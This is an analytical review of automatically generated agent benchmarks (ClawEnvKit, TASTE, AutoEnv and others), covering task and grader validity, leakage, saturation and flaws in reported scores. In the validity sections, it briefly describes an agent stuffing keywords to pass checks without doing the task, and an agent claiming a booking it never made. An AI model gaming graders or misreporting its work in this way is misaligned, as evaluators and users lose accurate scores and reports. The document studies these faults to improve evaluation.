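# Benchmarks of automatically generated agent tasks: whether they can be saturated and whether their scores can be trusted

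## What is an agent benchmark, and why generate its tasks automatically?

An agent benchmark is a set of practical tasks for AI systems, with software that sets up each task, lets a system attempt it and scores the attempt. An agent here is a language model that works in several steps and acts through tools. It can search an inbox, edit a file or open a web page, then use the result to decide what to do next. Earlier tests of language models were mostly sets of questions scored against an answer key. An agent's work is harder to score because it may end in a sent email, a changed database or a written report, and there are usually many acceptable versions of each.

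For most of the field's history, people wrote such tasks by hand. Researchers have since built generators, programs that create the tasks along with their data and scoring rules, usually by calling a language model. A generator can produce a thousand tasks in less than a day. How far to trust scores on these tasks depends on how the benchmark turns an agent's run into a score.

### One task, from instruction to score

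*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task generator of the same name and includes several tasks it produced. In one, an engineering team has finished a two-week stretch of work, and its manager wants a short status report from a to-do list before a meeting. The report should show which tasks are open, in progress or complete, what their priorities are, and which are tagged "urgent" or "blocker".

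The agent uses a mock service instead of a real to-do application. A mock service simulates an online service, responding to requests as the real one would and recording what the agent does. This one holds seven invented to-do items, two tagged "urgent" and two tagged "blocker". The agent has four tools, including one that lists the items.

A language model only produces text, so it also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. The harness passes the model's request to the mock service, feeds the reply back to the model, and repeats this until the model gives a final answer or five minutes run out. When Li and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in eight harnesses and in a bare loop, its mean score ranged from about 53% to 69%. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI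 agents* also says.

In a typical run, the agent first requests the list. This request may fail, because the mock service returns an error or stalls on about a quarter of calls to test whether the agent tries again. Once the seven items arrive, the agent sorts them and writes its report. The service records every call, with its parameters and result, in an audit log.

A grader, which can be fixed rules, software tests or another model, then turns the run into a score. In this example, it first applies a safety rule that sets the whole score to zero if the log contains a call that deletes an item, because the manager asked only for a review. It then applies six weighted checks.

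| Weight | What the check looks for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | The agent called the tool that lists the items | Audit log |
| 20% | The report contains item identifiers and the words "blocker" and "urgent" | Keyword search |
| 20% | The report groups the items correctly by status | LLM judge |
| 25% | The report points out risks and blockers | LLM judge |
| 10% | The report does not contain the word "deleted" | Keyword search |
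| 10% | The report covers status and priority | Keyword search |

An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader, usually with written criteria. In ClawEnvKit, the judge receives the criterion, the agent's report and a summary of the log, then picks one of six scores between 0 and 1.

Suppose that an agent satisfies all the rule-based checks, which carry 55% of the weight, and that the judge awards 0.9 for the grouping and 0.7 for the risks. The completion score is the weighted sum of the checks:

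0.55 + (0.20 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.7) = 0.905

The final score also takes in robustness, the share of injected errors from which the agent recovered:

final score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

With no safety violation and full recovery, the run earns 0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2, or about 0.92.

An environment consists of the instruction, the tools and data, and the grading rules. Li and colleagues write it as E = (P, M, C), where P is the task in plain language, M is the set of tools plus the audit log, and C is the list of checks with their weights. The notation is useful because each part can go wrong separately.

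The log is needed because an agent's account of its own work is weak evidence. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Grading combines rules with a judging model because they have different strengths. Rules are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. A judging model can handle free text, but its marks can vary between runs and have to be checked against human judgment.

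### What can come between ability and score

People consult a benchmark to learn an agent's completion ability, which is how reliably it does what a task requires, whatever form its answer takes. A completion score depends on the grader as well as the agent, because it is the sum of the checks that one particular grader applied to the agent's runs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions under which the score can be used as a measure of the ability.

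Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Suppose the generator left the tags off all seven items in the to-do task. No agent could then tell which items were urgent, so even an excellent agent would fail. A task is also invalid if an agent can solve it without the intended ability. For example, if the agent's working folder already contained a finished report, an agent that could not use the to-do service might copy it.

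Outcome validity holds when the grader's verdict agrees with whether the agent did the task. For example, an agent might find the urgent items and list them by title, which would satisfy the manager. The report would still lose marks because one of the checks looks for identifiers, which the instruction doesn't ask for. If a stricter grader required identifiers, the report would fail outright. That would be a false rejection, in which the grader fails a run that did the task.

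A false acceptance is a pass for a run that did not do the task. An agent might fetch the list, paste in all the identifiers, and add the words "urgent", "blocker", "status" and "priority" without sorting anything. It could still get the full 55% from the rule-based checks. Even if the judge gave it zero, full marks for robustness would bring its final score to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.64, above ClawEnvKit's default pass mark of 0.5.

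Bad tasks and bad grading need different remedies. In the case of the missing tags, the grader makes no mistake, since the agent did not deliver the report. The low score is still misleading, and a better grader would not fix it. Agent benchmarks built by people also have these faults. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used ones and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

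### Why people turned to generation

The most obvious reason to generate tasks automatically is that writing them by hand takes a lot of labour. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how people wrote a suite for the same kind of office-assistant agent. For each task, an author chose an ability to test, wrote the instruction and drafted a scoring plan. The team then built the mock services and turned the plan into checks. A second author reviewed the result, and the team ran several models on the task to see whether it was trivial, impossible or badly graded. Li and colleagues estimate that this kind of work takes about two hours a task, or 208 hours for 104 tasks. ClawEnvKit generated 1,040 tasks in 18 hours for about $80 in model fees, or roughly a minute and less than eight cents each.

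The comparison somewhat overstates the generator's advantage. The two hours are an estimate, and the calculation compares a person's working time with a machine's running time. ClawEnvKit also started from a library of 15 mock services that its developers took from Claw-Eval, so the $80 excludes the human work behind every generated task that uses those services. Li and colleagues also report a 13,800-fold saving, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. At eight cents per generated task, it implies that a hand-written one costs over $1,000, or more than $500 an hour. Even so, writing tasks is now so cheap that it can cost less than using them. Li and colleagues estimate that a single run through all 1,040 tasks costs $20 to $50 with Claude Haiku and $100 to $300 with the larger Claude Opus.

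A second pressure comes from leakage. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which includes published tests, often with their answers. A model that has seen the answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of leakage. The study gave four public base models (which have been through only the first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and a test question, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in its input. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, word for word with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake from the original. For two of the other models, the figure was below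 10%.

Giving no credit for any leaked example lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. The model might have solved some of those problems without the leaks, so the 16.6-point drop is best read as an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed.

Agents show related signs. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) studied Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with hidden tests. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that existed only in those tests as though they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor never did so. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which partly replicates this study, found that a Kimi K3.1 model working on a harmonization in the style of Bach could list the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test enforced, although the instructions mentioned none.

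In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. Human experts revealed each problem to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and noted when it produced details that nobody had supplied. For every model tested, they found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the problems. The researchers then renamed, reordered and rewrote parts of the software without changing what it did, and reworded the problem descriptions. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower success rates on problems that arose after the models' release, so memorization is probably a better explanation for the drop than added difficulty.

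Fixed tests also lose their value when models get better at the tasks, and it can be hard to tell from scores alone whether a gain is legitimate. Anthropic notes that models went from 40% to more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

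In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were close together and near the highest level anyone had reached. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but curation by experts seemed to help. This apparent benefit of expert curation is a slight reason to doubt that machine-written tests will last longer, although the comparison is complicated by the fact that expert-made and machine-made benchmarks also differ in age.

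### Claw-Eval and its generated counterpart

Claw-Eval is named after OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on whichever model the user chooses and acts through email, calendars, files and similar services. The suite now contains 300 human-verified tasks with 2,159 separate checks. Its graders use fixed rules wherever a rule is enough. In support of this choice, Ye and colleagues report that an LLM judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules had caught, even though it had read the full record of each conversation and the grader's source code. It missed the same 12 when it was also given the audit logs.

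Auto-ClawEval is the generated counterpart of Claw-Eval. Li and colleagues used ClawEnvKit to generate ten new tasks for each of the 104 tasks in Claw-Eval on 1 April 2026. ClawEnvKit used each original task only as a guide to which services the new ones should involve, and reused none of its instructions or grading criteria. Automatic checks on form, coverage and feasibility replaced the second author's review. Auto-ClawEval has 1,040 tasks in 24 categories, including finance, email and file recovery.

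Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, averaged 80.6% on the part of Claw-Eval that covers ordinary office services and 52.4% on Auto-ClawEval, which tests similar work. The gap has several possible causes. The harnesses differed, and Auto-ClawEval injected errors that the main Claw-Eval runs left out. The generated tasks may also be harder or more often impossible, or their graders may more often reject good work.

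Li and colleagues describe their environments as "contamination-free by construction", which is reasonable for newly generated tasks. Once the 1,040 tasks are public, though, they can leak into training data like any others, and models can become too capable for them to be a useful test. The generator can easily produce another thousand, but these may resemble the old ones, including in whatever made those easy or faulty. We therefore need to find out whether scores on such a benchmark track agents' ability to complete tasks, and whether the benchmark can stop being useful even with an unlimited supply of new tasks.

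## How are tasks generated, and what do the automatic checks establish?

A generator has to produce an instruction, the data behind the tools and a set of grading rules, and these have to fit together. In a hand-written benchmark, the author usually works out a solution while writing the task, and a colleague or a model then tries the task. An automatic pipeline needs a substitute for both steps. Pipelines differ most in whether an agent has completed the task before it enters the benchmark.

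### From a request to an environment

ClawEnvKit turns a request in ordinary language, such as "generate 10 email management tasks, medium difficulty", into environments of the form E = (P, M, C), where P is the task, M is the interface and C is the grading rules. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, researchers usually describe an environment by its possible states and how each action leads from one state to another. This doesn't work for an office assistant, because an email can contain any text. Li and colleagues point out that the software side is much smaller, since the environment's state is just the contents of a few databases inside the mock services.

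People have already programmed most of those services, along with 15 kinds of check, such as keyword searches. To make a new environment, a language model mostly fills in a form by writing the instruction, listing the tools, inventing the records, and picking the checks and their weights. This makes generation far easier, but a grader can test only what the 15 kinds of check can express.

Task generation begins with a parser, which makes a single model call. It picks the services and the difficulty, then breaks the user's request into actions for the agent to take, objects that must exist in the environment, and constraints on the agent's behaviour. In a request to test how an agent schedules meetings, creating a calendar event would be an action, the meeting's details would be an object, and not deleting existing events would be a constraint.

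The generator then prompts a language model to write the whole environment from this list and a description of the available tools. The prompt steers the model towards checking outcomes, with instructions not to count calls or require exact values in non-critical fields, presumably so that the grader doesn't penalise an agent for taking an unusual route. It also specifies that fixed rules should carry 40% to 60% of the weight and an LLM judge the rest. To keep the tasks varied, the generator shuffles the order of the services, rotates the tool each task should centre on, and gives the model the names of the last ten tasks.

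If no suitable mock service exists, the generator designs one with four to seven operations, builds and tests it, and asks the user to confirm it before adding it to the library. If the task involves files, such as a document to read or an image with text in it, a separate step prepares them and puts them in the agent's workspace.

One of the resulting tasks involves a calendar, a contact directory and a Gmail-like email service. The user asks the agent for an overview of the week's events. If an event has attendees from outside the company, the agent should also look up their contact details, send each a short reminder, and report whom it contacted. The generator filled the calendar with six events, four of which have external attendees, and added six contacts and two old emails. It covered the request as follows.

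| Part of the task | Checks and their weights |
|---|---|
| Find the week's events | The log contains a call that lists events (15%) |
| Look up the external attendees | The log contains a call that searches the contacts (10%) |
| Send each of them a reminder | The log contains a call that sends an email (15%); an LLM judge rates the emails (15%) |
| Summarize the events and confirm who was contacted | The output contains event and attendee names (20%); an LLM judge rates completeness (25%) |
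| Leave the calendar alone | A safety rule forbids deleting events |

The agent is instructed to send a reminder to every external attendee, but a single email satisfies the rule about sending because the generator tends to produce checks that don't count calls. The LLM judge has to decide from a summary of the log whether the agent contacted all the attendees.

### What ClawEnvKit's validator tests

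ClawEnvKit validates each environment's format, coverage and feasibility before accepting it. If a task fails, the pipeline regenerates it up to three times and discards it if it still fails.

The format check consists of 12 tests that ordinary code can run. They confirm, for example, that the task has at least three scoring checks, that the weights add up to roughly one, that every tool belongs to a real service, and that no rule forbids an action that another rule requires. They also limit the LLM judge to 55% of the weight, or 65% in tasks that depend on files. An environment that passes will load and produce a score, but the task may still be impossible, or the rules may have little to do with the instruction.

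The coverage check compares the environment with the parser's list. An action must be available as a tool and must appear in a scoring check or in the judge's criteria. An object must appear in the data, the instruction or the judge's criteria, and a constraint must appear in a safety or scoring rule. An action can pass this check without being fully tested. In the calendar task, sending emails counts as covered even though the rule is satisfied after the first email.

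The coverage check also can't detect anything the parser missed, because it compares the environment with the parser's list and never with the original request. For Auto-ClawEval, the requests were along the lines of "Generate a medium-difficulty task using the Gmail service", which contains almost nothing specific to cover. The check therefore probably had little to check for most of the 1,040 tasks.

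Feasibility is the hardest property to establish, and ClawEnvKit tests it with one model call. The model reads the environment and looks for contradictions, such as a task that asks for tomorrow's emails or a grading rule that relies on information the agent can't reach. No agent attempts the task, so a pass shows only that the model found no contradictions in one reading, which is much weaker evidence than a successful run.

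One of the three tasks that Li and colleagues present as representative may be an example of what such a reading can miss. The agent must restore a corrupted database from its journal, a file in which database software keeps recent changes. The only file in the environment is a text file with recovery instructions and details of the database. Unless the text somehow includes the database and the journal, the agent has nothing to restore. The format tests wouldn't catch this, because the one file that the instruction mentions does exist.

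These checks put the benchmark's "100% validity" in perspective. Li and colleagues define validity as a yes-or-no property:

Valid(E) = 1 if every check in C can run on the interface M and the weights sum to one, and 0 otherwise

The pipeline discards environments that fail this test, so a figure at or near 100% is almost guaranteed. The figure means the environments are well formed and executable, but it doesn't measure task validity in Zhu and colleagues' sense.

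Li and colleagues' measure of coherence comes closer to that. A language model rates from 0 to 1 whether the tools supply everything the task needs and whether the rules capture its purpose. Auto-ClawEval averaged 0.59 and the hand-written Claw-Eval 0.51. This comparison is of little use, however, because Claw-Eval keeps its grading rules in program code that the rating model could not inspect, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also rated the clarity of the instructions from 1 to 5, and Auto-ClawEval averaged 3.54 and Claw-Eval 3.38, but a task with clear instructions can still be impossible.

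The benchmark runs provide some of the missing evidence that the tasks are solvable. Scores cluster near the maximum with most of the harnesses, so agents evidently can do many of the tasks. But that conclusion relies on the same generated graders, and it leaves open whether the tasks on which every agent did badly are solvable.

### TASTE starts from a solution

ClawEnvKit writes a task and then checks for reasons it might not work. *AutoGym* (2026), which describes another generator, criticizes earlier systems for generating a task before establishing that the environment contains a valid solution that a program can verify. Its pipeline first writes a blueprint of the acceptable solutions, then builds the environment and the grader from it.

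*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents TASTE, a method that first samples a sequence of tool calls and then invents a situation that would require it. Keren and colleagues used it to extend τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In these tasks, the agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model and works on the company's database. The grader compares the final database with the one that a reference sequence of calls would produce, so the agent can make different calls as long as the database ends in the same state.

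The main reason to start with the calls is to make the tasks more varied, since people who start with a scenario tend to reuse the same few patterns. The corrected version of τ²-Bench has 50 airline tasks, but their reference solutions use only 30 different sequences of tools, with an average length of 2.8 calls. TASTE's 50 airline tasks all use different sequences, with an average length of 11.4 calls.

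#### Sampling the calls

Most random sequences of tools make no sense. For instance, an agent can't change the flights on a reservation it has just cancelled. TASTE learns which sequences are plausible with an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous n − 1. Keren and colleagues set n to 3, so the model predicts each tool from the two before it.

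The model is "contrastive" because it keeps two tables of counts. C⁺ records how often each tool followed each pair of tools in plausible sequences, and C⁻ does the same for implausible ones. A language model decides which sequences are plausible. For a candidate tool t after a context c, which is the preceding pair, the first table gives the score

S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + λ₀) / (Σ C⁺(c, t′) + Nλ₀)

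where the sum runs over all N tools. The small constant λ₀, set to 0.1, keeps a combination that has not yet occurred from getting a score of zero. S⁻ is the same expression with the counts from C⁻. The probability of choosing t is then proportional to

(S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ)^T(k)

where λ, set to 1, controls how much the implausible examples matter. The exponent T(k) depends on the number of attempts so far, k, and falls from 3 towards 1:

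T(k) = 1 + 2e^(−k/1500)

Suppose that the model has produced a call that looks up a reservation and a call that cancels it. Its next call might send the customer a compensation certificate, which has followed this pair eight times in plausible sequences and never in implausible ones. Or it might change the reservation's flights, which has followed the pair ten times in implausible sequences and never in plausible ones. The certificate's S⁺ is 8.1/0.1 = 81 times that of the flight change, and its S⁻ is 10.1/0.1 = 101 times smaller. With an exponent of 1, the certificate is therefore 81 × 101, or about 8,200, times as likely as the flight change. The plausible examples alone would make it only 81 times as likely. The exponent is larger early in training, which widens such gaps and keeps the model to well-supported combinations, and smaller later, which lets it explore more.

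In each of 3,000 training iterations, TASTE samples a sequence, has the language model judge it, and updates the counts. When the language model rejects a sequence, it also identifies the calls that caused the problem, and TASTE adds only the combinations ending in those calls to C⁻. In the airline domain, the language model accepted 6.7% of sequences of randomly chosen tools, 16.7% from a sampler based only on the existing tasks, and 86.7% from the fully trained sampler. These percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests small samples, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

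It is less clear that the sampler works better than asking a strong model for sequences. Keren and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write 100 airline sequences and compared them with 100 from TASTE. TASTE's set had 68 distinct sequences and GPT-6 Luna's had 56. TASTE also repeated combinations of tools much less often, though GPT-6 Luna spread its calls slightly more evenly over the individual tools. The comparison didn't test whether the sequences in either set were plausible, so we can't tell how much of TASTE's extra variety would lead to usable tasks.

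#### Choosing sequences and writing the tasks

TASTE next draws 2,000 different sequences and sorts them into as many clusters as the benchmark needs tasks, 50 for the airline domain and 114 for each of the others. The distance between two sequences is the lowest total weight of edits that turn one into the other. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights has a weight of 0.33, because the tools do similar jobs. Replacing a tool that reads data with an unrelated one that also reads data has a weight of 0.66. Replacing a reading tool with a writing tool has a weight of 1, as does adding or removing a call. TASTE then takes the most central sequence, or medoid, from each cluster, which favours typical patterns while keeping the chosen sequences different from one another. If the language model rates a medoid as implausible, TASTE tries the nearest other member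 of the cluster.

Two model calls turn a sequence into a task. One writes a scenario and detailed instructions for the simulated customer, and the other creates the database records. The tasks are deliberately easy. In one airline task, the customer politely gives his user ID and both reservation numbers, then asks for each change in turn.

TASTE then runs six checks on this base task. Fixed rules confirm that every call has all its arguments, that the records it refers to exist, that the database has the right structure, and that the reference sequence runs successfully. A language model reviews the task against the company's policy. Finally, a verifier agent has to complete the task while talking to the simulated customer.

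Keren and colleagues gave the verifier agent the reference calls as hints, in shuffled order and with about 30% of the arguments in each call hidden. For example, the agent might see that it has to send a certificate, but not to whom or for how much. The hints are partial because complete ones would let the agent copy the solution without engaging with the customer, while without any hints it might fail a valid task because the task is hard.

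Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on tasks from the original τ²-Bench, using a later correction of that benchmark to tell which were faulty. All of the airline tasks that the verifier passed were valid, as were 97% of the retail tasks it passed. It wrongly rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail tasks. They conclude that a task which passes is "almost certainly valid".

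This is a little too strong, because those percentages also depend on how many tasks were faulty to begin with. Only 17 of the 136 tasks in the test set were faulty, and the reported figures imply that the verifier passed two of them. If half of a generator's tasks were faulty, about 13% of the tasks passed by a verifier with the same error rates would be faulty. The true share could be quite different, since 17 cases are too few to estimate the error rate well. Keren and colleagues also inspected the 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved, and found them all valid.

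The hints could also let the verifier finish a task that an ordinary agent couldn't. About two-thirds of the arguments remain visible in a typical call, so a hint might supply a fact that the customer's instructions omit. A pass still proves more than ClawEnvKit's feasibility check does, because an agent has reached the target state through the tools and the conversation.

#### Making the tasks harder

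Once a base task passes, three more model calls make it harder without changing the reference solution. The first selects from a human-written catalogue of ways the customer can mislead the agent. The second adds decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. The third rewrites the customer's instructions to exploit the decoys.

In the harder version of the airline task, Liam Cohen won't give his reservation numbers. He has a second, similar booking to Newark, wants to pay with a card that isn't on file, and claims a higher membership status than he has. He also demands $150 in compensation instead of the $50 he asks for in the base version. The correct calls stay the same, but the agent has to check his claims against the database. Success rates on a sample of such tasks were 36% to 55% lower than on their base versions.

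TASTE checks the harder version again with the policy review and the verifier agent. If it keeps failing, TASTE tries a milder rewrite and, if that fails too, uses the base task. The whole process costs about $2.60 per finished task, compared with less than eight cents for ClawEnvKit. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the sequences, wrote the base tasks and served as the verifier, so a misunderstanding of the airline's policy could pass through every stage. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how the results depend on the choice of generator and verifier.

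### AutoEnv generates the rules as well

ClawEnvKit and TASTE mostly place new tasks in services that people have built. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also generates the rules of each environment. The environments are small text games, such as mazes, farming simulations and puzzles, meant to test whether agents can cope with unfamiliar rules.

AutoEnv has a language model expand a theme into a description of the goals, rules and rewards. It converts this description into a structured specification, from which coding agents write the program. The program has separate layers for the rules of the world, what the agent can observe, and how those observations appear as text or images. The coding agents also write a level generator and a validator that estimates the highest possible reward on each level. They then test and repair their code for up to 40 rounds.

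Zhang and colleagues tried this on 100 themes, with three checks in succession:

| Check | Passed | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: a simple agent plays briefly without a crash or a hang | 90 of 100 | 90.0% |
| Level generation: the program produces levels that its validator accepts | 87 of 90 | 96.7% |
| Reliability: a weaker model does not consistently beat a stronger one | 65 of 87 | 74.7% |

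The overall success rate was therefore 65.0%. The average cost was $4.12 per theme, including those that failed, or about $6.34 per usable environment. Human review improved the success rate. A person had checked 25 of the themes for vague or conflicting rules before any code was written, and 80% of these led to a usable environment, compared with 60% of the others.

The execution check shows that the program runs, at least for a short time. The level generation check shows that it can also produce levels that meet its own validator's conditions, such as having a reachable goal. The same coding agents wrote both the game and the validator, so they may have made the same mistake in each. The validator's estimates of the highest reward are approximate, and agents playing the game sometimes exceed them, scoring above 100%.

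In the reliability check, two agents play each game, one using GPT-4o-mini and the other the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently earns more, Zhang and colleagues assume that the rewards are close to random and discard the game. This is a sensible way to catch a badly broken reward, and it removed 22 of the 87 remaining environments, more than the other two checks together. It doesn't show that a game is solvable, because a game passes if both models score zero.

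Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of the 65 remaining environments for their benchmark, AutoEnv-36. In one of them, a memory-matching game, Qwen-2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored zero. None of the learning methods that the researchers tried on Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3.1 helped. The game may just be very hard, or it may be faulty, and the reliability check can't show which.

Using this check on a benchmark meant to compare models is also somewhat circular. On AutoEnv-36, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12% and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 34%. Zhang and colleagues treat the gaps between models as evidence that the benchmark measures ability, but part of the gap between these two comes from the selection, because the researchers had already thrown out games in which GPT-4o-mini did better. The check did not use the other five models, so their results are better evidence.

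#### Why the inverted games had higher scores

Eight of the 36 games have inverted meanings. In these, poison might restore health while water reduces it, so an agent has to learn from experience rather than rely on the words' usual meanings. The seven models tested averaged 40.7% on the inverted games and 34.9% on the ordinary ones, although Zhang and colleagues had expected the inverted games to be harder.

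To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took three ordinary games and inverted what the agent sees without changing the rules. In a grid game, for example, they swapped the symbols for walls and open floor. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the swap after moving through what looked like a wall, but it still never reached the treasure. Across the experiment, scores fell by 68.8%. Inversion evidently makes a game harder, so they conclude that the generator had probably made its inverted games simpler in other ways.

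Other details of the benchmark fit this explanation. The inverted games have slightly shorter programs (414 lines against 469) and slightly fewer possible actions. Six of the eight also hide part of the game's state from the agent, which usually lowers scores and is another reason to expect them to be harder. The evidence is limited because it comes from eight inverted games and an experiment with one model on three other games.

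The finding matters for any benchmark that reports results by category. All eight games had passed every check, but no check compares the difficulty of one group with that of another. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that models are especially good at handling misleading descriptions. The 24 categories in Auto-ClawEval could also differ in difficulty, because a generator may write simpler tasks for one service than for another.

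### How strong is each check?

Other recent generators validate tasks more strictly. *CrossEnv* (2026) replays the reference solution from the initial state and requires it to satisfy every grading rule. Independent agents then attempt the task to test whether it can be solved from the instruction and the tools. The replay can succeed on a task that the agents can't solve, for example if the reference solution sends an email to an address that appears nowhere in the agent's instruction or data.

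*HERA* (2026) describes a particularly thorough procedure. A model writes the grading rules before anyone solves the task, so it can't fit them to one solution. A separate solver then has to finish the task in a fresh environment, using only the instruction and the tools that any agent would have. The pipeline replays the recorded run and tests whether the grader rejects wrong or incomplete outcomes. In the calendar task, one such outcome would be emailing only one attendee, which ClawEnvKit's rule about sending emails would accept.

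The table ranks the checks from weakest to strongest. Passing a stronger check is better evidence that an agent can do the task and that the grader will recognize a correct solution.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format and start-up tests | The environment runs and produces a score | The task may be impossible, or the rules may be irrelevant to it |
| Coverage test | Each requested item appears in the task and its grading | A rule may test the item only superficially |
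| One model reads the task | The model noticed no contradiction | Faults that appear only when an agent uses the tools |
| A weaker and a stronger model play | The weaker one did not consistently win | Both may fail because the task is faulty |
| Replay of a reference solution | At least one series of actions satisfies the grader | The instruction may omit facts that the solution uses |
| Solved run with hints | An agent can reach the goal with some help | The hints may supply a missing fact |
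| Solved run from the instruction alone | The task is solvable as other agents will see it | The grader may also accept bad work |
| Solved run, plus wrong outcomes that the grader rejects | The grader can tell a solution from those particular errors | It may accept other errors or reject other good solutions |

The order is approximate because the checks detect different faults. For example, a coverage test can reveal a missing safety rule that a solved run would not. *ClawGym* (2026), which generates tasks for the same kind of assistant as ClawEnvKit, therefore assesses the task and its grader separately. It notes that graders are particularly hard to check in this area. Programming benchmarks can often reuse tests that people wrote for real software, but an office task needs its own grader, which may have to assess a report, a spreadsheet or a set of changed files.

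Running agents on the tasks can reveal some faults that are easy to miss on paper. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tests agents on several benchmarks, including DigiWorld and MobileWorld. During preparation for those tests, eight MobileWorld shopping tasks failed in every run of every model because the shopping app had a broken component. A model that read only the instructions and grading rules could not have detected this fault.

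Even so, a run graded as successful is only as convincing as its grader. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which generates tasks for agents that operate computers, checks each run in three ways: with the task's own grading program, an LLM judge, and an agent that inspects the environment before and after the run. It still warns that runs and judgments "do not by themselves establish task validity", and adds five more tests of solvability, difficulty and the grader's reliability.

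Requiring a solved run also removes tasks that are valid but too hard for the solver. TASTE's verifier rejected between a sixth and a quarter of valid tasks, even with hints. A benchmark filtered this way may contain few tasks beyond the solver's ability, and those tasks would best distinguish stronger models. ClawEnvKit avoids this bias by accepting tasks that no agent has solved. But if every agent fails a task, the validator's approval does little to show whether the task is hard or broken.

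## Do low scores show lack of ability or faults in the test?

Li and colleagues ran eight models on Auto-ClawEval's 1,040 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.4, averaged only 58.8%. They conclude that the benchmark leaves "substantial headroom for improvement". This is right if the agents lost marks by failing to do the work. But faulty tasks, poorly documented tools and overly strict graders also lower scores, and a more capable model may not be able to recover marks lost for these reasons.

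### The published results

The table gives the results for the eight models. Safety is the share of runs without a violation, and a violation sets a run's score to zero. Robustness was 100% for every model, so they differ only in safety and completion.

| Model | Safety | Completion | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.3% | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
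| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| GLM-5 | 90.2% | 45.3% | 50.1% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 89.0% | 46.2% | 49.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 90.5% | 43.8% | 49.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.0% | 35.5% | 43.6% |

Li and colleagues seem to have run these models in a bare loop that does little more than pass tool calls back and forth, since the settings they list for the models are those of the loop. They then ran one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the loop and in eight full harnesses. ClawEnvKit connects these harnesses to the mock services in three ways. OpenClaw uses a plug-in. Four others use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. For the remaining three, ClawEnvKit adds an example command for every operation to the prompt.

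| Harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 | Connection | Safety | Completion | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | Example commands | 87.5% | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| Claude Code | MCP | 94.7% | 64.1% | 67.0% |
| Hermes | Example commands | 87.6% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| OpenClaw | Plug-in | 93.8% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| NanoClaw | MCP | 94.6% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| CoPaw | Example commands | 89.7% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
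| ZeroClaw | MCP | 94.6% | 51.4% | 57.1% |
| Bare loop | Function calls | 95.4% | 38.3% | 53.3% |
| PicoClaw | MCP | 91.2% | 48.3% | 53.2% |

Seven of the eight harnesses that Li and colleagues tested outperformed the bare loop, by up to 15.7 points according to their paper. They write that all eight did, but their table lists PicoClaw at 53.2% and the loop at 53.3%, a negligible difference.

The loop's figures are also inconsistent. With completion at 38.3% and safety at 95.4%, the mean score can be at most 0.8 × 38.3 + 0.2 × 95.4 = 49.7%, even if every safety violation happened in a run that had completed nothing. Putting the loop's averages into the scoring formula gives 48.3%, five points below the published mean, while the same calculation comes within 1.5 points for every other row of both tables. Completion of about 45% would fit, so the 38.3% may be a misprint. If the mean is wrong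 instead, PicoClaw did beat the loop, and the largest gain from a harness was about 21 points.

### One model in different harnesses

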